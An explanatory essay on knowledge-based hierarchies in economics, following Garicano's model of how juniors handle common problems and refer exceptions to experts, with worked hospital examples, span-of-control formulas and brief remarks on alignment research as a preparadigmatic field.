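# Knowledge hierarchies: how experts handle exceptions, and what this implies for alignment research

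## The problem of scarce expert time

In a knowledge hierarchy, people with limited training handle common problems and pass uncommon ones up to people who know more. The economist Luis Garicano published the standard mathematical model of this in 2000. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the research that grew out of that model, most of it about wages, firm productivity and international trade. The idea is much older than the model, and most people who have worked in an office or a hospital will recognise it.

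On a hospital's cardiac ward, for example, residents (doctors still in training) look after the patients from day to day. Most patients have one of a fairly small number of conditions, and a resident who can treat those needs no help for most of a shift. Occasionally a patient's symptoms match nothing the resident knows, and the resident calls the senior physician. The physician could treat the routine patients too, probably better than the residents do. But while treating them, she couldn't answer calls about the unusual cases, and nobody else on the ward can answer those.

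### Why expert knowledge runs short

A physician who has learned to recognise a rare disorder can use that knowledge again and again without further study, but her time is limited. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg define knowledge as the ability to solve the problems that come up in production, and they trace the whole organisational difficulty to this mismatch between knowledge that anyone could reuse without limit and a holder who has only so many hours. If each call takes fifteen minutes, the physician can take thirty-two in an eight-hour day. Reading more journals would widen the range of calls she can answer, but she could still take only thirty-two a day.

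The residents should learn to treat common conditions themselves and ask the physician about rare ones, rather than all learn everything. Suppose the ward has ten residents and sees a certain disorder once a year. If all ten study it, each uses the knowledge about once a decade. If only the physician studies it, one person does the studying and uses it every year. But when every resident meets a condition daily, all ten should learn it, because their calls would swamp the physician. Which conditions are common enough for the residents to learn depends on how much effort learning takes compared with asking, and Garicano's model makes this comparison exact.

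The physician need not be cleverer than the residents for this argument to hold. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that a hierarchy is worthwhile even among people who start out identical. Most of them specialise in routine problems and a few specialise in the rest, and this division of work creates the gap in knowledge between the two groups. In this version of the theory, experts earn more only to make up for what they spent on learning.

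### The terms

A *problem*, in this literature, is any obstacle that someone must solve before a unit of work yields output, such as an undiagnosed patient, a stopped machine or, in research, an experimental result that makes no sense. The *junior* meets the problem first and does the productive work. Garicano's term is "production worker", and neither term implies anything about age or talent. An *expert*, Garicano's "problem solver", spends working time answering what juniors cannot solve. In the simplest version of the theory, the expert produces nothing directly, so a physician helps patients only by helping residents who would otherwise be stuck.

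An *exception* is a problem beyond the knowledge of the junior who meets it, whether or not anyone else can solve it. Whether a problem is an exception therefore depends on who meets it. A blocked artery may be an exception for a resident in her first week and routine for her a year later. An organisation can reduce its exceptions by training people, even if the problems stay the same.

A *referral* is when a junior passes a problem to someone they expect to know more. If that person turns out not to know more, the problem may be passed on again. People with the same knowledge and the same place in the order of referral make up a *layer*. In a hospital, the residents are one layer and the physicians another, and a large hospital may have a third layer of specialists whom the physicians call. The *span of control* is the number of people at one layer for each person at the layer above, so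 a ward with eight residents and one physician has a span of eight. The span here depends on how many people's questions an expert can answer, whereas in management the phrase usually suggests how many people a boss can supervise. One physician can therefore support more residents when each resident needs less help.

### Why the junior has to ask a person

A stuck resident needs a physician on call partly because much of what physicians know is in no textbook. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that its holder finds hard to write down. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, began from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face in a crowd without being able to list its features, and an experienced clinician may sense that a patient is in trouble before she can say why. Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought tacit knowledge was a crucial part of science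 as well as of craft. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an article on the education site infed, emphasises the hunches and informed guesses that researchers act on in exploratory work but can't state as propositions.

Experts in a knowledge hierarchy spend time even on questions they can't answer. A reader can quickly check a book's index to see whether it covers a topic, but to learn whether the physician knows the answer, the resident has to describe the case to her, and she has to think about it. In Garicano's model, every referral takes some of the expert's time, whether or not the expert can answer it.

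If problems came with reliable labels, a clerk could send each patient straight to the doctor who handles that condition. Common and rare conditions would each have their own specialist, and there would be little point in a ladder of people who know progressively more. Garicano's case for the ladder depends on reliable labels being scarce. A junior doctor often knows only that she can't solve the problem, so her best first step is to ask someone who handles the next most common range of problems. Real hospitals mix the two arrangements. A rough label such as "something is wrong with the heart" is enough to send a patient to the cardiac ward before anyone knows the exact problem, and junior doctors there pass the cases they can't handle up the ladder.

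### Where the idea came from

Managers had a version of this before economists did. In *Shop Management* (1903), the engineer Frederick Taylor described an "exception principle". He had seen managers swamped with letters and reports, initialing each one and believing that this kept them in touch with the business. He wanted managers to receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions to past averages or to the standard, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager could then get a full view of progress in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day considering broader policy and judging the important people under him.

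Taylor's principle is an ancestor of the knowledge hierarchy, but his exceptions are unusual figures in a report, which an assistant picks out. In Garicano's theory, an exception is a problem that has stopped someone's work, and that person brings it forward. Taylor also wanted to move as much of the "brain work" as possible into a planning department and expected workmen to follow instructions on details they had once settled themselves, whereas Garicano's juniors settle everything they can. *Shop Management* does come close to Garicano's theory on one point. Taylor told company directors that more "non-producers" per producer could mean economy rather than red tape, provided the non-producers had enough to do.

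Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, similarly said that he worked on exceptions and that routine detail did not reach his office. Managers still call this management by exception.

Economists came to the subject through the dispute over central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. A shipper makes a living from knowing this, but a planning board could not learn it from statistics in time to use it. Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with "the man on the spot". This person also needs some way to learn what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices provide it. When tin becomes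 scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

A price works as a message to users of tin because they need to know so little. A resident looking at a heart rhythm she has never seen needs much more than a number, and a knowledge hierarchy is one way of getting it to her. Hayek set this kind of case aside. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, but remarked that this merely shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. That difficulty may be manageable in a hospital, which has examinations and track records to go by, but it is harder in a young research field, where people may disagree about who the experts are.

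In the 1970s Jay Galbraith, a theorist of organisation design, described the managerial hierarchy as a device for handling exceptions. Rules and routines cover the situations an organisation has foreseen, and employees send the unforeseen ones upward until they reach someone who can decide. Galbraith also saw that employees send more exceptions upward as the work becomes more uncertain, and that past some point the people at the top cannot keep up.

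The economist Harold Demsetz supplied the remaining piece in 1988, when he wrote that "direction substitutes for education". Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the line as the best expression of the idea behind their own work. People can use knowledge they lack in their work if someone who has it tells them what to do. A resident can give the right drug because the physician named it, even if the resident hasn't yet learned the pharmacology. This works only if the person giving directions knows the answer, which is usually the case in a hospital.

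Other economic theories of hierarchy give managers different work. In research that followed Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in 1978, managers watch subordinates who might otherwise slack. In Roy Radner's work of the early 1990s, a hierarchy processes information faster because many people can each process part of the data at once. A knowledge hierarchy would be useful even if every junior worked hard and there were no data to combine, because its experts answer questions that the juniors cannot.

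### When most problems are exceptions

The cardiac ward runs smoothly because most of its patients are ordinary. In research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, most problems may not be routine. People in the field often call it *preparadigmatic*, meaning that it lacks agreed problems, methods and standards for a good answer. The term comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who contrasted such fields with "normal science", where researchers solve puzzles inside a framework they all accept.

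People disagree about how well the description fits alignment. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short reference entry, applies it both to alignment in general and to agent foundations, the branch that looks for basic theory about what agents are. According to the entry, though, researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but lack shared concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. Alignment is still far from resembling a hospital ward where a first-year resident can treat most of the patients alone.

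Galbraith's remark about overload suggests part of what happens to an organisation of juniors and experts when most problems are exceptions, and Garicano's model allows a more exact answer. Nobody appears to have published an application of the model to alignment research, so any conclusion about alignment is inferred from a theory of firms and depends on how far the theory's assumptions hold there.

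Whether more expert time would help depends heavily on the kind of exception. A resident may call about a disorder that she has never seen but the physician has treated twenty times. If calls like this pile up, the ward is short of expert hours, and it can hire a second physician or teach the residents to handle the most frequent calls. A resident may also call about a disease for which no one has found a treatment. This is an *open problem*, one that nobody in the organisation or the field can yet solve. A second physician would not help this patient, because she would know no more than the first. Somebody has to find the treatment, which is different work from answering calls and may take years.

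A junior who is stuck often cannot tell whether someone already knows the answer or nobody does. Tacit knowledge makes this harder, since the lack of a written answer is poor evidence that no answer exists. In a research group, a senior colleague may have tried the same approach years ago and seen why it fails, without writing it down. The junior can find out only by asking, which takes the colleague's time even if the colleague does not know the answer.

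## How a hierarchy divides problems between juniors and experts

A resident has to decide which conditions to learn and which to ask about. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) gave economists a way to calculate this. The calculation is easiest to follow starting with a person who has nobody to ask.

### One person working alone

The problems a resident might meet can be arranged along a line, with the most common at the left end and rarer ones further right. The resident learns to solve every problem from the left end up to a position z, at a *learning cost* of c per unit of the line. Every hour she meets one problem at random, and she produces one unit of output if she can solve it and nothing if she can't.

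F(z) is the share of all problems that lie between the left end and z, so it is also her chance of solving the next problem she meets. The density f(z) measures how common problems are at z itself. If she knows everything up to z and then learns a further short stretch of length ε, her chance of success rises by about f(z) × ε, and the study costs her c × ε. Her output after paying for her learning is F(z) − cz, which is greatest where

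f(z) = c.

More study is worthwhile only up to this point, because the problems to the right of it come up too rarely to justify the effort.

Suppose that f(z) = e^(−z), so problems get rarer by the same proportion with each unit along the line, and that c is 0.2, with the cost of study spread over the hours she will work. She should stop learning at z = 1.61, when she can solve 80% of the problems she meets. Learning costs her 0.32 units of output per hour, which leaves her with 0.48.

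The other 20% are exceptions, and hiring more people like her does not help with them. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's example, if one worker does not know how to program a robot, ten workers with the same knowledge will fail at it too.

### Adding someone to ask

Now suppose the resident can refer a problem to a colleague. The *helping cost*, h, is the share of the colleague's hour that one referral uses up. Garicano assumed that only the colleague loses time. Real residents lose some too, but *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) makes the same assumption and explains that it keeps the notation simple. The colleague spends h whether or not she has the answer, but h is less than 1, so explaining how to solve a problem takes less time than doing the work.

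The theory assumes that nobody can tell in advance who knows the answer to a problem. It also assumes that the same problem never comes back, so an answer helps the resident with one patient, but she learns nothing from it that she can use again. This is plainly false of a hospital, but it separates the question of who should know what from that of how people learn on the job. Everyone in the basic model has equal ability and refers problems honestly, and the aim is to maximize output per person, after subtracting the resources spent on learning.

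If a call takes fifteen minutes, h is 0.25. Twenty residents with the training described above meet twenty problems an hour and can't solve four of them. Four calls fill a physician's hour exactly. Because her knowledge now serves twenty people, she should keep learning well past the point where a person working alone would stop. With n juniors, her rule is

n × f(z) = c,

and with n = 20 she stops at z = 4.61, where problems are one-twentieth as common as at the residents' own stopping point. Between them, the residents and the physician can solve 99% of problems. The last 1% still reach her and take fifteen minutes each, with no result.

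Working separately, these twenty-one people would attempt twenty-one problems an hour and solve about seventeen. With the physician on call, they attempt only twenty, since she treats nobody herself, but they solve almost all of them. Output per person, net of learning costs, rises from 0.48 to 0.61. In this example, the ward would gain more by training the residents less and having the physician support fewer of them.

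### Producing or helping, but not both

Garicano also showed that the best organisation always has four features, because some rearrangement would improve any organisation that lacks one.

In the best organisation, each person only produces or only helps. Imagine two doctors who each spend half the day treating patients and half answering calls. Both must know the common conditions for their own patients and the rare ones for the calls. If one treats patients all day and the other answers calls all day, the ward gets the same hours of each kind of work, but each doctor has to learn only one of the two sets of conditions. People have to learn something only once, however many hours they use it, so it is best to use it all day. Garicano and Prat argue that if an expert's first hour of helping is worth more than an hour of production, so is every later hour, and she should therefore only help.

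For a similar reason, all the juniors should have the same training. If two groups were trained differently, one would produce at least as much per person as the other, after accounting for the expert time it needed. Since all juniors face problems from the same line, the organisation could give everyone that group's training.

In the model, answering calls fills all of a physician's time. Real physicians usually see some patients of their own as well. One likely reason is that calls arrive unevenly, so a physician who only answered them would sometimes have nothing to do.

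The best organisation also avoids teaching the same thing to people in different layers. The physician in the example sees only the cases a resident could not solve, so she never meets a problem from the first 1.61 units of the line. Learning to solve those problems would reduce her output by 0.32 units per hour, and she would never use the knowledge. This is an odd description of medicine, since physicians do know what residents know. It depends on the assumption that people can learn the rare problems without first learning the common ones.

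### Juniors learn the common problems

Juniors usually learn the common problems and experts the rare ones. The opposite arrangement would require exactly as much learning and solve exactly as many problems, so any advantage of the usual one must come from something else.

Suppose ten residents see 100 patients between them. Twenty patients have problem 1 and five have problem 2, and both problems take equally long to learn. At first, every resident knows only problem 2 and the physician knows problem 1. The residents treat five patients and refer twenty to the physician, who spends fifteen minutes on each referral, or five hours in total. If instead every resident knows problem 1 and the physician knows problem 2, the total learning time is the same and the same twenty-five patients get treated. But the residents refer only five patients, which takes the physician an hour and a quarter.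 She can use the time saved to support more residents.

The same swap works for any two stretches of equal length on the line. If an expert knows a stretch at z and the juniors know a rarer one at z′, swapping them reduces referrals by about f(z) − f(z′) per junior per hour for each unit of length. An organisation can keep making such swaps until the juniors know everything to the left of some point and the experts know only what lies to the right.

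Experts should follow the same order among themselves. Suppose one patient in the hundred has a new problem, problem 3, and the first expert passes what she can't solve to a second expert. The residents know problem 1, so six patients reach the first expert whatever she has learned. If she knows problem 2, she passes on one patient, and the two experts take seven calls in all. If she knows problem 3 instead, she passes on five, and they take eleven. So a junior should first ask whoever knows the next most common problems, and ask someone further up only if that fails. At some point the chance that anyone further up knows the answer is too small to justify another call, and the organisation gives up on the problem.

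People seem to grasp that managers should have the rarer knowledge, even when they can't discuss it. In *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens, 2021), groups of three chose their roles and knowledge over twenty rounds without communicating. Among groups that needed both a common and a rare kind of knowledge, 64% ended with two workers who had the common kind and a manager who had the rare kind. The reverse arrangement appeared in only 0.18% of cases.

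### Why each layer is smaller than the one below

The number of experts an organisation needs at each layer depends on how many problems get that far. If there are n₀ juniors, and everyone below a given layer can together solve the problems up to Z, then that layer needs

h × [1 − F(Z)] × n₀

people. The term in brackets is the share of problems still unsolved when they reach the layer.

A very large hospital might have 2,000 residents, each of whom can solve 80% of problems as before. They refer 400 problems an hour, which keep 100 physicians busy at fifteen minutes each. If the physicians know enough to raise the share solved to 95%, they pass on 100 problems an hour, and the hospital needs a layer of 25 specialists to handle them. If the specialists raise the share to 99%, 20 problems an hour remain, and a further layer would need five people.

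There would be fewer physicians than residents even if the residents knew nothing. They would then refer 2,000 problems an hour, which would need 500 physicians because h is 0.25. The second layer is always smaller than the first because h is assumed to be less than 1. Each later layer is smaller still because every layer solves some of the problems that reach it and passes on only the rest.

Kikuchi, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) also derive a pyramid in *Coase Meets Bellman*, from somewhat different assumptions. In their model, the cost of learning rises increasingly steeply as one layer takes on a wider range of problems, so there is reason to spread the range over several layers. But each time a layer passes problems on, it adds a fixed percentage to their cost. A problem that goes up three layers incurs this surcharge three times, so lower layers should solve more than higher ones.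 Each layer learns until learning one more problem would cost as much as passing it on. For instance, if learning costs rise with the square of the range and the surcharge is 25%, each layer covers a range 20% narrower than the layer below does and has 36% fewer people.

### Hard problems instead of rare ones

Some problems go to experts because they are hard, even if they come up every day. Garicano's theory covers these too, and he describes the problems juniors handle as the "most common or easiest" ones.

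In another example, two conditions each affect ten patients in every hundred, but a doctor can learn to treat condition A in one week and condition B in four. The ward again has ten residents and one physician. If the residents learn B and the physician learns A, they spend a total of forty-one weeks studying. If the residents learn A and the physician learns B, the total is fourteen. The residents refer ten patients in every hundred either way, so the swap saves study time instead of reducing referrals as it did when problems differed in frequency.

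The mathematics need not change if z measures weeks of study instead of a count of problems. Then f(z) is the share of problems that one more week of study enables a person to solve. Condition A has a value of 10% per week and condition B a value of 2.5%, so A belongs further to the left, and the earlier arguments apply to the line in its new order. (Strictly, they apply only if a doctor who does half the study for a condition can treat half of its cases.)

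When both frequency and difficulty vary, the order depends on their ratio. A condition that affected twenty patients in a hundred but took eight weeks to learn would also have a value of 2.5%, so it would rank equally with condition B despite being twice as common. An expert can therefore spend much of her day on problems that juniors meet all the time, if those problems take long enough to learn.

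### When experts must know what juniors know

In many kinds of work, people learn to solve uncommon problems only by practising on common ones. Most physicians, for example, could not have learned to recognise a rare heart rhythm without seeing thousands of ordinary ones during residency. Garicano and Prat use a version of the model that fits this case, in which a manager must know everything her workers know to solve the problems they refer to her.

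The expert still stops learning where n × f(z) = c, because the last problem she learns has the same learning cost and serves the same number of people as before. But she must now learn the first part of the line as well. With a single layer of experts, this reduces output only slightly. It adds 0.32 units per hour to the learning cost of the physician with twenty residents, which lowers output per person on the ward from 0.61 to 0.59.

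The cost of learning matters more when an organisation considers adding a layer. The hospital with 2,000 residents could do without specialists if its 100 physicians learned enough to reach 99%. With specialists, the physicians need to learn only enough to reach 95%, and just the 25 specialists have to study the rarest problems. The table gives the cost of the experts' learning for the whole hospital, in units of output per hour.

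| | 100 physicians only | 100 physicians and 25 specialists | Saving from the extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts skip what lower layers know | 59.9 | 35.8 | 24.1 |
| Experts must know it all | 92.1 | 82.9 | 9.2 |

The hospital has to weigh this saving against the time of the 25 specialists, who would add about 15 units an hour if they worked in an ordinary ward team instead. So the extra layer is worth having only when experts can skip learning the common problems. Otherwise, the specialists must learn everything from the left end of the line to 99%, including what the 100 physicians and 2,000 residents already know.

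Members of each further layer must know everything the layers below them know, so they repeat more of this learning, and they have fewer problems left to solve. An organisation whose members learn through practice should therefore have few layers, even if it faces the same problems as one whose experts can specialise from the start.

### What changes if problems have labels

All of this assumes that nobody can tell who can solve a problem before asking. In the hospital with specialists, the physicians receive 400 calls an hour and can't answer 100 of them. Those 100 go to the specialists, who can't answer 20. If every problem came with a reliable label that showed who could solve it and took no time to read, residents would send 300 problems an hour to the physicians and 80 directly to the specialists, and would not refer the other 20. The experts would take 380 calls an hour instead of 500,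 so the hospital would need 95 experts instead of 125.

Labelling a problem takes effort, since a junior must learn to recognise problems she can't solve and spend time examining them. *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2024) adds this kind of recognition to Garicano's model. If recognising a problem takes as much effort as solving it, Garicano's hierarchy is still the best organisation, since a junior may as well learn the solution. If recognition takes little effort, juniors learn to recognise all the problems that neither they nor the top experts can solve, and they send each one directly to somebody who can. Problems that juniors can neither solve nor recognise go to the top experts, who know how to solve the most unusual ones. Between these extremes, the best organisation is a mixture of the two.

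Rare problems are probably the most difficult to label well. Garicano and Prat describe a salesman who has to tell an engineer what is wrong with a customer's product, using a small vocabulary they agreed on in advance. The broader the word he uses, the longer the engineer takes to find the exact fault. In their simplest case, two words cover the whole range of faults. If faults are equally common throughout the range, each word should cover half of it. If faults are almost absent at one end and become steadily more common towards the other, the best word for the common end covers only 39% of the range but 63% of the faults that customers bring in, and the second word covers the rest. A sensible vocabulary is therefore precise about frequent problems and vague about rare ones. But juniors can solve most of the frequent problems themselves, so the ones they need to refer to experts tend to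 have the vaguest labels.

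## What sets the number of juniors per expert

The number of residents a physician can support depends on how often they call and how long each call takes. If n residents each meet one problem an hour and can solve a share F(z) of them, they refer n × [1 − F(z)] problems an hour. Each referral uses up a share h of the physician's hour, so she can keep up only if

h × n × [1 − F(z)] ≤ 1.

In the best organisation calls fill all of her time, so the number of residents per physician is

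n = 1 / (h × [1 − F(z)]).

The table gives this number for calls of six minutes (h = 0.1) and fifteen minutes (h = 0.25).

| Exception rate | Juniors per expert, h = 0.1 | Juniors per expert, h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 |

Training raises this number much more when residents can already solve most of their problems. If each call takes fifteen minutes, residents who learn to solve 95% of their problems instead of 90% halve their calls, so the physician can support 80 of them instead of 40. Learning to solve 5% instead of none raises the number only from 4 to 4.2.

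The physician's own knowledge does not appear in the formula, since it affects only how many of the calls end with an answer.

The formula also gives a ceiling, since it leaves no slack for calls that arrive together. Suppose each call takes eighteen minutes and calls come at random. By standard queueing theory, residents would wait about thirty-six minutes on average if calls kept the physician busy 80% of the time, and about eighty minutes if they kept her busy 90% of the time. The wait grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. To keep waits short, a ward has to give each physician fewer residents than the formula allows.

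### Choosing the span and the training together

The time constraint applies to any amount of training, but an organisation also has to choose that amount. This choice affects the span more than the length of a call does.

The calculation is simplest when problems become exponentially rarer along the line, so that F(z) = 1 − e^(−λz). Here λ measures *predictability*, or how strongly problems cluster among the common ones. A person who learns the first unit of the line cannot solve 37% of problems when λ is 1, and 61% when λ is 0.5.

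With an exponential distribution, the remaining problems become rarer at the same rate however many the lower layers have already solved. Each layer of experts therefore faces the same choice as the one below, and if there is no limit on the number of layers, the best span, s, is the same at every layer.

The time constraint then determines how much everyone learns. To keep one expert busy for every s juniors, the juniors must refer a share 1/(hs) of their problems, which means they learn ln(hs)/λ units of the line. Each layer of experts must pass on 1/s of the problems it receives, so its members learn ln(s)/λ units. Counting the experts in all layers, there is one for every s − 1 juniors.

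Since some layer eventually solves every problem, each junior produces one unit of output an hour. After subtracting everyone's learning costs and dividing by the number of people, experts included, net output per person is

1 − 1/s − (c/λ) × [ln(hs) − ln(h)/s].

The term 1/s is the share of people who are experts and produce nothing themselves. The last term is the cost of learning. A larger span reduces the first cost and raises the second, and net output is greatest where

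s = λ/c − ln h.

At that span, the exception rate is 1/(hs) and net output per person is

1 − (c/λ) × [1 + ln(hs)].

These formulas hold while hs is greater than 1. If hs were smaller, juniors would have to refer more problems than they meet.

Suppose λ is 1, c is 0.1 and h is 0.3, so a call takes eighteen minutes. The best span is 10 + 1.2, or 11.2 juniors per expert. Juniors refer 30% of their problems, and net output is 0.78 per person. A person working alone with the same λ and c would learn almost twice as much as these juniors and solve 90% of problems, but her output net of learning would be only 0.67.

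Assuming unlimited layers makes little difference here. An organisation with a single layer of experts does best with about twelve juniors per expert and produces 0.77 per person. The ward with twenty residents to one physician had too many residents. Its c was 0.2 and its h was 0.25, and for those values the formula gives a best span of 6.4 residents per physician.

The next table shows how the example changes when problems become less predictable or calls become shorter. The learning cost stays at 0.1 throughout.

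| | Juniors per expert | Exception rate | Net output per person | Net output working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, h = 0.3 | 11.2 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| λ = 0.5, h = 0.3 | 6.2 | 54% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| λ = 1, h = 0.15 | 11.9 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| λ = 0.213, h = 0.3 | 3.3 | 100% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

### When problems become less predictable

Halving λ cuts the span from 11.2 to 6.2. Juniors learn slightly more of the line, 1.24 units instead of 1.21, but the problems are so much more spread out that juniors solve only 46% of them instead of 70%. More calls reach the experts, so each expert can support fewer juniors.

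Doubling the learning cost, c, would have had the same effect on the span, the exception rate and output as halving λ. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that learning cost and predictability matter in the exponential case only through their ratio, c/λ. When λ is halved, a junior has to learn twice as much to solve any given share of her problems. Someone who saw only the span and the exception rate could not tell whether an organisation's problems were unusually varied or unusually hard to learn.

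### Why shorter calls barely change the span

Halving the length of a call raises the best number of juniors per expert only from 11.2 to 11.9, because the best amount of training for juniors falls. Juniors then refer 56% of their problems instead of 30%, and the extra calls take up almost all of the time that the experts saved. If the juniors' training stayed the same, the number of juniors per expert would double to 22.4.

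The original example shows why. To reduce referrals by 1%, each junior has to learn another 0.01 units of the line, which reduces output by 0.001 units an hour, or 0.0112 for the 11.2 juniors who share an expert. The expert no longer has to learn that stretch herself, so the net loss is 0.0102. In return, the organisation needs 1% less of an expert. Needing one fewer expert would save 1.02 units an hour, made up of 0.24 for her learning and the 0.78 that an extra person would add. One per cent of this is also 0.0102, so the juniors have exactly the right amount of training.

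If calls become half as long and nothing else changes, each expert serves 22.4 juniors. Reducing referrals by 1% now means training twice as many juniors per expert, at a net cost of 0.0214, but still saves only about 0.01 of an expert. The organisation is therefore spending too much on training. It should train juniors less until the cost and the saving are equal again, at a span of 11.9 juniors per expert.

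Shorter calls raise output from 0.78 to 0.84, almost entirely because they reduce the resources spent on each junior's learning from 0.12 to 0.06 units an hour.

This result does not depend on the exponential line. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) starts from a two-layer hierarchy without AI, in which problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1 and a worker with knowledge x can solve those up to x. Its span is 1/[(1 − x)t], where t is the expert time that one consultation takes. This is the same time constraint in different symbols. At given wages, the best x is proportional to t, so halving the length of a consultation halves what workers should know. Shorter consultations can therefore reduce the span. For example, if consultations become half as long and workers go from solving 80% of problems alone to 40%, they need help three times as often, so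 the span falls by a third.

Therefore, if a manager introduces a better messaging system and her experts still support about as many people as before, she can't conclude that the system failed. She would need to know whether the organisation has since hired people with less training.

### When every problem is an exception

As λ falls further, the span keeps shrinking and juniors refer more of their problems. In the example, juniors stop learning anything when λ reaches about 0.213. Every problem is then an exception, and the span equals 1/h, or 3.3.

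Juniors who can't solve any problems are still useful in the model, because an expert needs only eighteen minutes to tell a junior how to do an hour's work.

At this point the juniors have no training left to cut, so halving the length of a call doubles the number of juniors per expert, from 3.3 to 6.7. In an organisation where juniors already solve most problems, the same change would mainly reduce their training.

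Output per person is lower when every problem is an exception, but the hierarchy's advantage over people working alone is larger. The hierarchy produces 16% more per person when λ is 1 and 41% more when λ is 0.5. When every problem is an exception, it produces three times as much, 0.53 compared with 0.18. If λ falls to 0.1, no problem is common enough to be worth learning for a person working alone, so her net output is zero. A hierarchy could still produce about 0.37 per person, because an expert can learn a rare problem once and then solve it for everyone who asks her.

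This advantage depends on the assumption that every problem can be solved at some layer. In the model, rare problems are hard to learn to solve, but anyone who puts in the effort can do it. A problem that nobody can solve would take eighteen minutes of somebody's time at every layer it reached and produce nothing. The formulas for output would then no longer hold, but the span of 3.3 would, because it depends only on how long a referral takes.

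A hierarchy may be the wrong way to look for a solution, even when one exists. *The First Time is Different* (Bernhardt-Walther, 2016) models problems that no one has solved before, where a firm doesn't know in advance which kinds of expertise it will need. In that model, hierarchies work best when some simple problems come up often. When the firm is very unsure which expertise will help, it does better with a flat team that brings a wide range of knowledge to each problem at once.

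### Effects on discretion, delay and layers

Easier learning, quicker help and more predictable problems all raise net output, but they change the organisation in different ways. Juniors' discretion is the share of problems they settle without asking anyone. A simple measure of delay is the average number of experts consulted per problem, which is 1/[h(s − 1)] in the exponential case. The table shows the number of layers for an organisation with a given number of juniors.

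| Change | Juniors per expert | Juniors' discretion | Experts consulted per problem | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning becomes cheaper (lower c) | More | Greater | Fewer | Fewer |
| Help becomes cheaper (lower h) | Slightly more | Less | More, if the span is above 2 | No definite sign |
| Problems become less predictable (lower λ) | Fewer | Less | More | More |

When juniors can learn more easily, they need experts less. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg give the example of a database that makes it easier to find things out. Juniors then decide more for themselves, each expert supports more of them, and the organisation needs fewer layers. They call this an improvement in information technology and distinguish it from an improvement in communication technology, which makes it easier to ask an expert and so leads juniors to decide less for themselves. Economists who treat computers and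 networks as a single technology would miss this difference.

Shorter conversations with experts can lengthen or shorten the delay before juniors get their answers, depending on how much of the delay is waiting and how much is talking. When h falls from 0.3 to 0.15 in the example, each conversation takes half as long, but the average number of experts consulted per problem rises from 0.33 to 0.61. Total talking time falls slightly, from 5.9 minutes per problem to 5.5. But if each referral means waiting until the next morning, the delay almost doubles.

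Cheaper communication also has an ambiguous effect on the number of layers. In the exponential formula, the span rises a little, so an organisation with a given number of juniors needs slightly fewer layers to reach one person at the top. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, however, describe firms as adding layers when communication becomes cheaper. The results differ because the formula assumes that organisations already have every useful layer, while real firms may lack a layer that only becomes worthwhile when communication is cheaper.

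When problems are less predictable, juniors have less discretion, but they may learn more or less. In the example, as λ falls from 1 to 0.7, learning rises from 1.21 units of the line to about 1.29, because juniors have to study more of the line to be of much use. Learning then declines, reaching zero at λ = 0.213, because problems become spread so thinly that it is better to leave the studying to experts. Delay rises throughout, and when every problem is an exception, a problem goes to 1.4 experts on average.

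Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also find, in their model of growth, that easier communication can either encourage or discourage innovation. An organisation builds up layers of experts around one technology, and adopting a radically new technology makes their knowledge obsolete. When communication is hard, organisations stay small, so people lose little by switching. When it is very easy, a new technology is valuable because an organisation can exploit it thoroughly. In between, the existing organisation may be too valuable to abandon for the new technology. Easier communication can therefore slow long-term growth, even to zero, although it still makes people better off. Easier learning, by contrast, reduces the need for large organisations and speeds up growth.

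### How an organisation grows

The exponential formula treats people as divisible, so an organisation can use a tenth of an expert. Lorenzo Caliendo and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg instead required every firm to have exactly one person at the top. In their version, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe it, the average cost of production first falls and then rises as a firm with a given number of layers grows. Firms with more layers reach their lowest average cost at a larger size.

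In an organisation with one expert and twelve juniors, and the costs from the original example, the juniors solve 72% of their problems themselves. If the organisation grows to sixty juniors and keeps a single expert, she can answer only 3.3 calls an hour from all of them combined, so they must learn to solve 94%. Net output per person falls from 0.77 to 0.69, only slightly more than a person produces working alone, because sixty people have to learn fairly unusual problems that each will rarely meet.

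If the organisation adds a middle layer of six experts between the juniors and the person at the top, the juniors need to solve only 67% of their problems, less than when there were twelve juniors, and output returns to 0.77 per person. Growth therefore raises the juniors' knowledge while the number of layers stays the same, and lowers it when the organisation adds a layer. Since firms in the model pay people for what they have learned, wages in the existing layers should move the same way.

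### Problems too rare to keep an expert busy

Any organisation eventually reaches problems that come up too seldom to occupy a full-time expert. Suppose it has P juniors and a single expert at the top. She has time for 1/h referrals an hour, so a share 1/(hP) of all problems reaches her. Like every other layer in the exponential case, she leaves 1/s of these unsolved. The share of problems too rare to staff in-house is therefore about

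1/(shP).

With a span of 11.2 and an h of 0.3, a small organisation with 11 juniors and one expert leaves 2.7% of its problems unsolved, or about one in 37. A large organisation with 1,400 juniors would have about 125 experts in the first layer, 11 in the second and one at the top. It leaves only 0.02% unsolved, about one in 4,700. (The formula is exact only when the top layer has one person. An organisation with several people there leaves a larger share unsolved, though less than s times as much.)

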